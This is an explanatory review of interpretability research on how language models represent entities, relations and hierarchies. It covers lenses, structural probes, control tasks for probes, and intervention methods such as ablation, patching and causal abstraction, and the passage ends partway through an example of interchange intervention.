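# Evidence for layered entity and relation representations inside language models

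## Entities, relations and three meanings of layered structure

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve these predictions. Nobody programs in a list of countries or a rule that dogs are mammals, yet the trained model correctly completes sentences about capitals and mammals, so its internal numbers must hold these facts in some form. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally, including what form these facts take.

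Researchers often describe entity and relation representations as "layered" or "hierarchical", but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the internal vectors for dogs, mammals and animals fit inside one another. Others mean that the early parts of the network do different work from the late parts, or that a model answers a two-step question by way of an unstated middle step. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for another, and some methods of analysis introduce structure that is easy to mistake for the model's own. The prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" can illustrate most of the terms needed to make these distinctions.

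### From prompt to next word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another, keeping one vector per token position. The vector at a given position and layer is an activation. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). The champagne prompt has nine positions if each word makes one token.

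Each layer has two parts. Attention collects information from the current position and from earlier ones, so at "is" it can bring in what previous layers have stored at "champagne" and "capital". The traffic runs one way: nothing at "is" can reach "champagne". The feed-forward block works on each position by itself. Both parts add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly adapted:

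h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the activation at position i after layer l, a is the output of attention and f is the output of the feed-forward block. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. A later layer can cancel something in the stream by adding its negative, but it can write only to this stream. The residual stream is therefore the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out. If one layer computes "France" and a later layer uses it, the information must pass through these vectors, where researchers can look for it.

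After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. In a capable model, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

### Entities, mentions and relations

An entity is a particular thing that a text can refer to, such as France or Michael Jordan. A mention is the stretch of text that refers to it. "Paris" and "the French capital" are two mentions of one entity, while "Paris" in a story about Texas is a mention of a different one. A mention often covers several tokens, and then no single token identifies the entity. In "Michael Jordan", for example, "Jordan" alone could be a country. A mention can also describe an entity without naming it, as "the country that makes champagne"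 does for France.

A relation links two entities or concepts. Facts are often written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, has capital, Paris). Answering the champagne prompt requires two triples, (champagne, comes from, France) and (France, has capital, Paris). France is an intermediate entity because it is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, and appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

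Some relations can be applied again to their own results. A dog is a kind of mammal, a mammal is a kind of animal, and so a dog is a kind of animal. "Is a kind of" and "is part of" behave this way and form category hierarchies. "Has capital" does not, since applying it to France gives Paris, which has no capital.

### Concepts as directions

The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, a model whose activations had two numbers instead of thousands might add (1, 0) wherever the text concerned France and (1, 1) wherever it concerned capital cities. Its activation for Paris would then be (2, 1). We can read a concept off an activation by taking its inner product with a reading vector, which means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. With the reading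 vector (1, −1), Paris gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1.

| Word | What the model added | Activation | Read with (1, −1) | Read with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| champagne | France | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tokyo | capital city | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | France and capital city | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Reading with the vector (1, −1) measures how French something is and ignores everything else. The model adds the vector (1, 0) for France, but reading with that vector gives Tokyo the same French score as champagne, because the vectors added for France and for capital cities overlap. The reading vector also fails when used for writing. Adding (1, −1) to Tokyo, which is at (1, 1), to make it French gives (2, 0), which is twice the France vector and has no capital-city component.

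Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a vector used to read activations and a vector added to them are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Evidence about one applies to the other only with an extra assumption about how to measure angles. For example, a researcher who can separate French from non-French activations has not yet found a direction that will edit them. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the same caution for image models.

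The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Days of the week are evidence against the strong version because models arrange them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Results for relations are mixed. The survey cites work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear form for pairs that often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

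### Reading a middle layer as words

The unembedding matrix turns the last activation into words. Nothing stops a researcher from applying it earlier, and that is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its own unembedding. In GPT-2 the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right type, and the guesses then converged on the final prediction. Two facts about training make it plausible that this works at all. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easy option, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither fact is a guarantee. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the lens would then return noise. Something of the kind does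 happen: on the model GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got nothing interpretable from the logit lens before layer 21. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of coordinates in another way. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic. Take the activation at some layer and position, change it very slightly, and record how the final-layer vectors shift at that position and at all later ones. For small enough changes the shift is proportional to the change, so a matrix describes it, the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over a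 thousand prompts, which gives one matrix J per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The J-lens produces a ranked list of the words that an activation makes more likely, now or later, in an average context. It averages Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. If the averaged Jacobian, J, is the identity matrix, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used averaged Jacobians to build one linear map per relation, such as a "plays instrument" map that takes Miles Davis to "trumpet".

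One comparison by Gurnee and colleagues shows how the lenses differ. On a two-step question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but only fragments in the layers below. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the network because it is trained to anticipate the output, which makes it poorly suited to finding intermediate entities.

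The evidence for the J-lens is thinner outside Anthropic's models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, reports a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelt words reproduced the original results, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker. A LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. Its main score was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction. The J-lens did worse on tokens one to five places ahead as well, which is harder to explain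 away because its design should have helped there.

The J-lens has one entry per vocabulary token, so an entity whose name takes several tokens has no entry of its own. It also returns a flat list, without the relations between the concepts in it. For example, reading "spider", "legs" and "eight" off an activation shows that these concepts are present, but not how they connect in a triple.

Another limit is that the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, which could be due to the model or the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the lens. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with a single linear map, and in Qwen3-8B the error of that replacement grew with the distance to the output. An early readout that doesn't show an entity is therefore weak evidence that the entity is absent.

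### Three claims under one word

"Layered" can mean that the geometry of activations reflects how categories nest. The vectors for dog, cat and whale would share a component for mammal, and the vectors for mammals and birds would share a component for animal. Someone with only the vectors could then rebuild the tree of categories.

Layered structure can also mean that the network processes text in stages, with different kinds of information becoming available at different depths, in a pattern that holds across many inputs. A model might first join the tokens of a name, then retrieve facts about the person or thing named, and finally choose the next word.

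Layered structure can also describe the steps a model takes to reach one answer. On this claim, the model gets from champagne to Paris by first arriving at an intermediate entity, France, and then computing Paris from it.

A system can satisfy any one of these and fail the other two. The vectors in a pre-transformer table of word vectors could nest perfectly, but the table has no layers for stages to occupy and computes no answers. A transformer could have stages in the order just given, yet represent each category in an unrelated direction and recall the capital of the champagne-making country as a single memorised fact, without representing France as an intermediate step. Another transformer could represent France at layer 10 for the champagne prompt, and Japan at layer 30 for the same question about sake. It would always compute the middle step before the answer, but no depth would have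 a specific function, and its vectors for France and Japan might have nothing in common that marks both as countries.

Nanda describes how a model could answer the champagne prompt without a middle step. The word "champagne" contributes a general French component, the word "capital" contributes a direction for capital cities, and their sum gives Paris, as in the table above: (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The model adds the two contributions in parallel and never uses France as the subject of a second triple. A lens might still show "France", because the vector for "France" would also contain the French component. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's models, because of experiments that edit the intermediate entity, but suspects that it fits some of the country and capital pairs in Qwen.

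### Four tests of rising strength

Each of these claims requires at least that the structure be decodable, meaning that a probe, a small model trained on activations, can recover it. A claim can fail this test because the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99 percent.

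The result should also be specific: it should disappear under a fair control, which applies the same analysis in a setting where the structure is absent. If the result remains, the method has produced it. In the GPT-2 post, deleting all but the largest one percent of the entries in J made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 test prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens score well whatever the prompt is, so a lens whose output did not depend on the prompt could have beaten the logit lens in the same way.

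The third test is whether the model uses a structure, so that changing the representation changes the output in the predicted way. A structure can be decodable and specific without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the J-lens readouts whatever the task was. They then replaced the vector for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The representation therefore passed the test for the first task but failed it for the second. However, the replacement covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could have drawn on the unchanged passage when continuing it.

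The most demanding test is whether an edit to one part of a structure has the right consequences for the related parts. If a vector represents the entity France, then replacing it with the vector for China should change the capital, the language and the continent together. An edit that produced Beijing and left the continent as Europe would have changed one answer but not the entity. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, all three changed. Across 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the right new answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The edits worked best for countries and badly for number words. The test also applies to categories. An edit that turns a whale from a mammal into a fish should change whether it has gills but not its size.

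## Reading a tree from activations with a linear probe

The usual tool for finding out whether a property is decodable is a linear probe. A researcher runs many texts through a model without changing its weights, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each one with the property of interest, such as the part of speech of the word at that position. The probe computes a score for every possible label from the activation h:

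scores = A h + b

To fit the probe, the researcher chooses the matrix A and the constants b so that the right label gets the highest score as often as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts that weren't used to fit it. Each row of A is a reading vector, so a linear probe can detect only what lies along fixed directions.

A tree consists of links between words, unlike a part of speech, which belongs to a single word. Hewitt and Manning (2019) therefore built a probe that predicts distances between words instead of labels, described in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*.

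### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning worked with the grammatical trees of sentences, in which every word except the root has another word as its parent. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the same work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four edges apart in the tree. "Chef" is one edge from "was", because the chef is the one out of food. These edges are grammatical links rather than facts about entities, but the method applies to any tree whose nodes have activations.

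The structural probe is a matrix B, the same one for all sentences. Hewitt and Manning fitted it so that for every pair of words i and j in a sentence

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of edges between i and j

where ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector, the sum of the squares of its entries. They fitted a separate matrix so that ‖B h_i‖² matches the depth of word i, the number of edges between it and the root. The distances give the shape of the tree, and the depths give its direction, since the deeper of two neighbours is the child.

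The predicted distances give a tree when all the words of a sentence are joined by the set of links with the smallest total distance. On newspaper sentences, the best layer of BERT-large, a transformer that reads text in both directions, gave trees with 82.5 percent of the true edges, compared with 48.9 percent from joining each word to the next. The depth probe picked the right root in about 90 percent of sentences. Each BERT-large activation has 1,024 numbers, but a matrix B with 64 to 128 rows did as well as a full one, so the tree takes up a small part of the space. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this method, with 64 rows.

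### A tree that fits exactly

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues explained why squared length works better here than length. Suppose a tree has "animal" at the root, "mammal" below it, and "dog" and "whale" below "mammal". Each of the three edges gets its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and each node sits at the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root.

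| Node | Edges on the path from the root | Vector | Squared length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| mammal | e1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dog | e1 + e2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| whale | e1 + e3 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The squared length of each node's vector equals the node's depth, and the squared distance between two nodes equals the number of edges between them. Dog minus whale is (0, 1, −1), with squared length 2, and the path from dog to whale through mammal has two edges. Dog minus animal is (1, 1, 0) and whale minus animal is (1, 0, 1), both also with squared length 2. The three pairs of direct neighbours each differ by a single edge vector, which gives 1. Subtracting one node's vector from another cancels the edges shared by their paths from the root and leaves one perpendicular step for each edge between the two nodes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the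 squared lengths of these steps add up to the squared distance.

Ordinary straight-line distance cannot always reproduce the distances in a tree. Suppose mammal is linked to animal, dog and whale, with each link having length 1. Animal and dog are then 2 apart, so mammal would have to be the midpoint between them. For the same reason, it would have to be the midpoint between animal and whale. Dog and whale would then be the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

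Activations also contain much information unrelated to the tree. Suppose a fourth number records how common a word is, with 5 for dog and 1 for whale. The squared distance between the two words is now 2 + 16 = 18. A matrix B that keeps only the first three numbers brings the squared distance back to 2, and the purpose of fitting is to find such a matrix.

A model could produce this geometry one edge at a time, by adding a random new vector to the parent's vector for each child. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the distances would be nearly right. The step from child to parent can also differ between edges. In this example, dog loses e2 to become mammal, while whale loses e3. The claim that concepts share a common child-to-parent step is separate and has its own evidence. BERT only roughly matches the ideal geometry. Coenen and colleagues found that the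 average squared edge length, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation.

### Why a high score is ambiguous

The probe is trained on correct answers, so some of its success may come from what it learns in training. If the activations preserve which words a sentence contains and in what order, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn to parse sentences itself, and its score would not be evidence that the model parses them.

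A probe too simple to parse a sentence can still use shortcuts such as word identity. Hewitt and Manning tried their depth probe on word vectors that carry no information about context or word position. It still picked the right root in 54.3 percent of sentences, presumably because some kinds of words, such as verbs, are much more likely to be roots. Similarly, a probe could predict depth in a tree of categories from word frequency alone if general words such as "animal" are more common than specific ones such as "dachshund".

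Distance in the sentence is a third shortcut, since almost half of all edges join neighbouring words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured its effect with structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one feature at a time. With adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The probes still did far better than a baseline based only on distance, so distance can account for only part of their success.

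### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No language model can have learned these made-up labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising that word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

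Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model with a recurrent network in place of a transformer:

| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. The result was worse for grammatical trees, where the probe with a large hidden layer scored 92.3 percent on real edges and 93.0 percent on invented ones. The control task created the invented edges by attaching each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the choice made at random and then fixed for that word.

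Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Selectivity tests only whether a probe has memorised words, because its control task gives each word a random label. A probe that relied on distance in the sentence would fail that task and therefore score as highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the standard check, and overstates what it shows by taking a high value to mean that the activations encode the property.

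Researchers can instead test for a suspected shortcut by randomising labels. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the average margin was 0.284 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 for a slightly smaller Qwen model.

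Accuracy on random labels may also depend on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) evaluates a method that gets labels by prompting the language model, without a separate classifier. It reports that this method reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap, the method's selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the control task assumes, without proof, that activations cannot help predict random labels.

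### Untrained networks, small probes and unseen branches

Another control uses the same task but a model that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, and the structural probe recovered 59.8 percent of edges. It recovered 77.0 percent from ELMo's trained first layer, which has the same capacity, so training accounts for about 17 points. BERT-large scores higher still, but it also has a different architecture, so comparing it with the random baseline does not isolate the effect of training.

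An untrained network can be a misleadingly strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech was almost as accurate on the random layer (96.3 percent) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was much lower, at 20.6 compared with 31.4. Random weights leave the identity of each word easy to recover, so the probe can compensate for missing grammatical information by memorising words.

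A smaller probe has less room to memorise, as the version with 10 hidden units shows. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe, but it did not reliably help. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity for parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. A small probe can also miss structure that is there. In predicting grammatical edges, the probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9 percent and the simplest one 89.0 percent. The difference could come from memorising or from information that no linear probe can read. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* concludes more generally that a probe shows only whether a model encodes something in a form that this probe can extract.

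Researchers can also make memorising useless by testing the probe on words it has never seen. Hewitt and Liang note that no probe can beat chance at predicting a new word's random label. For a tree of categories, this means holding out whole branches. A probe trained on poodles and beagles may place terriers correctly just by detecting that they are dogs, so a fairer test would hold out all reptiles. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar test, in which grammatical probes failed to generalise to sentences made of nonsense words.

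Failure on an unseen branch is hard to interpret, though, because a probe can fail even when the activations contain a perfect tree. If the training data for the four-node tree leave out "whale", the first two numbers are enough to reproduce all the distances among animal, mammal and dog, so fitting doesn't force B to keep the third. If B drops it, the probe maps whale to the same point as mammal, at distance 0 instead of 1. This is less of a problem for grammatical trees because the same few dozen relations recur from sentence to sentence.

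### What predicts a structural probe's accuracy

An overall score also hides large differences between relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted structural probes to five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B, and scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the easiest to recover. Adverbial clauses were among the hardest, although they are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries. An example is the link between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them".

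Two properties of a relation turned out to matter most. One is how far apart its two words usually stand. The other is how varied its heads are, the head being the upper word of each edge. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x is the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with similarity 0, the inner sum is 1/2 for each and H is 1 bit. If the two heads are perfect synonyms, with similarity 1, the inner sum is 1 for each and H is 0.

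For BERT-base, the share of a relation's edges that the probe recovers is then approximately

1.045 − 0.252 × (mean of log distance) − 0.082 × H + 0.163 × (standard deviation of log distance)

This formula accounts for 73.6 percent of the variation between relations. With natural logarithms, it predicts a drop of about 17 percentage points when all the distances double, and about 8 for each additional bit of variety among the heads. The same pattern appeared in all five models but not in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so word statistics without word order are unlikely to explain it.

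Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that models represent grammatical relations less abstractly than a grammar would, since an abstract rule should apply regardless of the words involved. The weakness could instead lie in the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that edges between neighbouring words heavily outnumber long edges in the training data, so a probe trains on fewer long ones. A correlation across relations cannot distinguish between these explanations. Vigneaux and colleagues also fitted only one probe per stage of each model, and they say nobody has yet shown that the models use what the probes detect.

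### Trees in a reasoning task

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for trees that a model must use to solve a task, rather than trees that describe the grammar of its input. Each prompt showed a binary tree with one or two levels below the root and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in turn. The nodes had random numbers as names, so that a probe could not memorise where a name belongs. The study tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three older chat models of similar size.

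Dawes and colleagues took the activations at the node names in the final answers to 1,000 such problems. They reduced these to the 10 directions with the most variance, then fitted one probe for distance and one for depth on half of the answers. Their distance probe uses ordinary length, which can exactly fit the distances along a single path but not those in a branching tree.

Both probes did better than the same probes scored against shuffled nodes. In the reasoning models, the distance probe's mean squared error fell as the models solved more problems, from 1.23 at 23 percent solved to 0.58 at 71 percent and 0.40 at 89 percent. A distance probe fitted on the small trees also worked on trees with three or four levels. The depth probe transferred poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3.

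Position in the text could explain much of the distance result. The nodes of a shortest path appear in the answer in order, so the number of edges between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the list. For the half of the problems that ask for a single path, a probe can get every distance in a correct answer from position alone. Such a probe would do worse on wrong answers, where places in the list don't match distances in the tree, and it would generalize to deeper trees when predicting distance but not depth. Dawes and colleagues observed these results and took them as evidence that the model represents the tree. Shuffling the nodes can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it also breaks the link between distance and position. Controls that hold position constant, like those for the chain-of-thought probes, would help.

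Dawes and colleagues also tested whether the models use what the probes found. They ablated the five distance directions and the one depth direction, removing them from the activations while the model answered again. Accuracy on problems that the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had solved fell about as much as when they removed the six directions with the most variance in its reasoning. The drop shows that the probes' directions matter to the answer, but not that they matter because they encode a tree, since the six high-variance directions were chosen without regard to trees.

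The same method gave less clear results on school mathematics problems. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step of a written solution depends on, and the probes had to recover the resulting graph. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Dawes and colleagues describe this structure as weaker than in the tree task, but the depth correlation they list for the tree task is only 0.37, possibly because that figure includes wrong answers. Removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points on problems it had solved, compared with 2.75 points for random directions. For the chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. They attribute the chat model's larger drop to a more fragile computation, not to a better representation of the hierarchy.

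### Probe scores and grammatical ability

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models with more accurate trees make fewer grammatical mistakes, as one might expect if models rely on the trees that structural probes find. It covers 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and measures grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

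Agarwal and colleagues fitted three kinds of syntax probe to every model, after subtracting the initial word vector from each activation to weaken the influence of word identity. They added a control probe that predicts how similar two words are in an older table of word vectors, a task that needs no grammar. The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5 percent of the variation in the models' BLiMP scores (adjusted R² 0.049, p = 0.117), and a probe that picks out each word's head explained none of it. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with what they refer to showed a significant link with any syntax probe. Even this link may be due to chance, since the control probe also correlated significantly with the models' scores on irregular word forms.

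They also looked at single sentences in four difficult test sets, identifying the edge that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success on that edge matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time. If each succeeded half the time, independently of the other, they would be expected to match 50 percent of the time.

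These results count against using probe accuracy to measure a model's grammatical ability, but they are weaker evidence that models don't use the trees. With 32 models, a modest correlation is easy to miss, and all of the models could depend on the trees while their BLiMP scores differ for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues did not edit activations, so their experiment cannot distinguish a tree that a model doesn't use from one that it uses along with other information.

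## Testing whether the model uses a decoded structure

An intervention can show whether later layers depend on what a probe decodes. The researcher edits an activation partway through a run, runs the remaining layers on the edited activation, and checks how the output changes.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Researchers mostly use three kinds of edit. Each acts along a direction v, which is a unit vector, and v·h is the inner product of v with the activation h.

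Removal, also known as ablation, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

The edited activation has an inner product of zero with v, so it no longer carries any information along v. If the model needed that information, its answers should get worse.

Steering adds a multiple of v, with a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + αv

Steering can show that a direction pushes the output towards a concept, but not that the model uses that direction when processing ordinary text. A large steering coefficient α can also create activations that no text would produce.

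Patching brings in values from a run on another text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of saving an activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the saved activation probably carried the location. Replacing the whole activation carries over everything else in it too, so researchers often patch along v alone:

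h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The two-number model from the first section adds (1, 0) for France and (1, 1) for capital cities. In the table below, removal and patching use the French reading vector (1, −1), scaled to length 1, and steering uses the France vector (1, 0).

| Edit | Before | After | France component | Capital-city component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "French" from Paris | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1.5 |
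| Steer Tokyo towards France | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Patch "French" from champagne into Tokyo | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 |

All three edits give the France component the intended value. Removal and patching also change the capital-city component, because the vectors for the two concepts overlap.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first systematic tests of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They reasoned that if BERT uses a property such as part of speech to predict words, removing that property should make its predictions worse. Removing one direction is seldom enough, since others may carry the same information. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed every direction it used, and repeated this with a new probe on what remained until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing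 the most common label. They then fed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. The score was high because the word was visible in the input in this experiment.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
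|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers could already have used the boundaries, so this result applies only to the last step of the computation. It also depends on the task. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent.

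The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence that the model uses the decoded structure. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and accuracy collapses even when the directions are random. The evidence is better for parts of speech and named entities, where removing random directions did much less damage. But the control matches only the number of directions, and removing the probes' directions may have taken out more of each activation than removing random ones did.

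Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal (p = 0.871). With six properties, however, only a nearly perfect correlation would have been significant.

### Causal abstraction

Removing a direction can show that it matters, but not how the model uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for interpretability. Researchers can use it to test the more specific claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They write the algorithm as a set of variables and match each variable with a part of the network. If the claim is true, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

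Suppose the algorithm for questions like the champagne prompt has two variables, the country and the attribute that the question asks for, and looks up the answer from both. Take two inputs:

- "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" sets the variables to France and capital, so the answer is Paris.
- "The language of the country that makes sake is" sets them to Japan and language, so the answer is Japanese.

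An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the value of one variable with its value from a second input, the source. The last column shows what an imaginary network might output.

| Base | Variable taken from the source | Variables after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| champagne | country | Japan, capital | Tokyo | Tokyo |
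| champagne | attribute | France, language | French | French |
| sake | country | France, language | French | French |
| sake | attribute | Japan, capital | Tokyo | Japanese |

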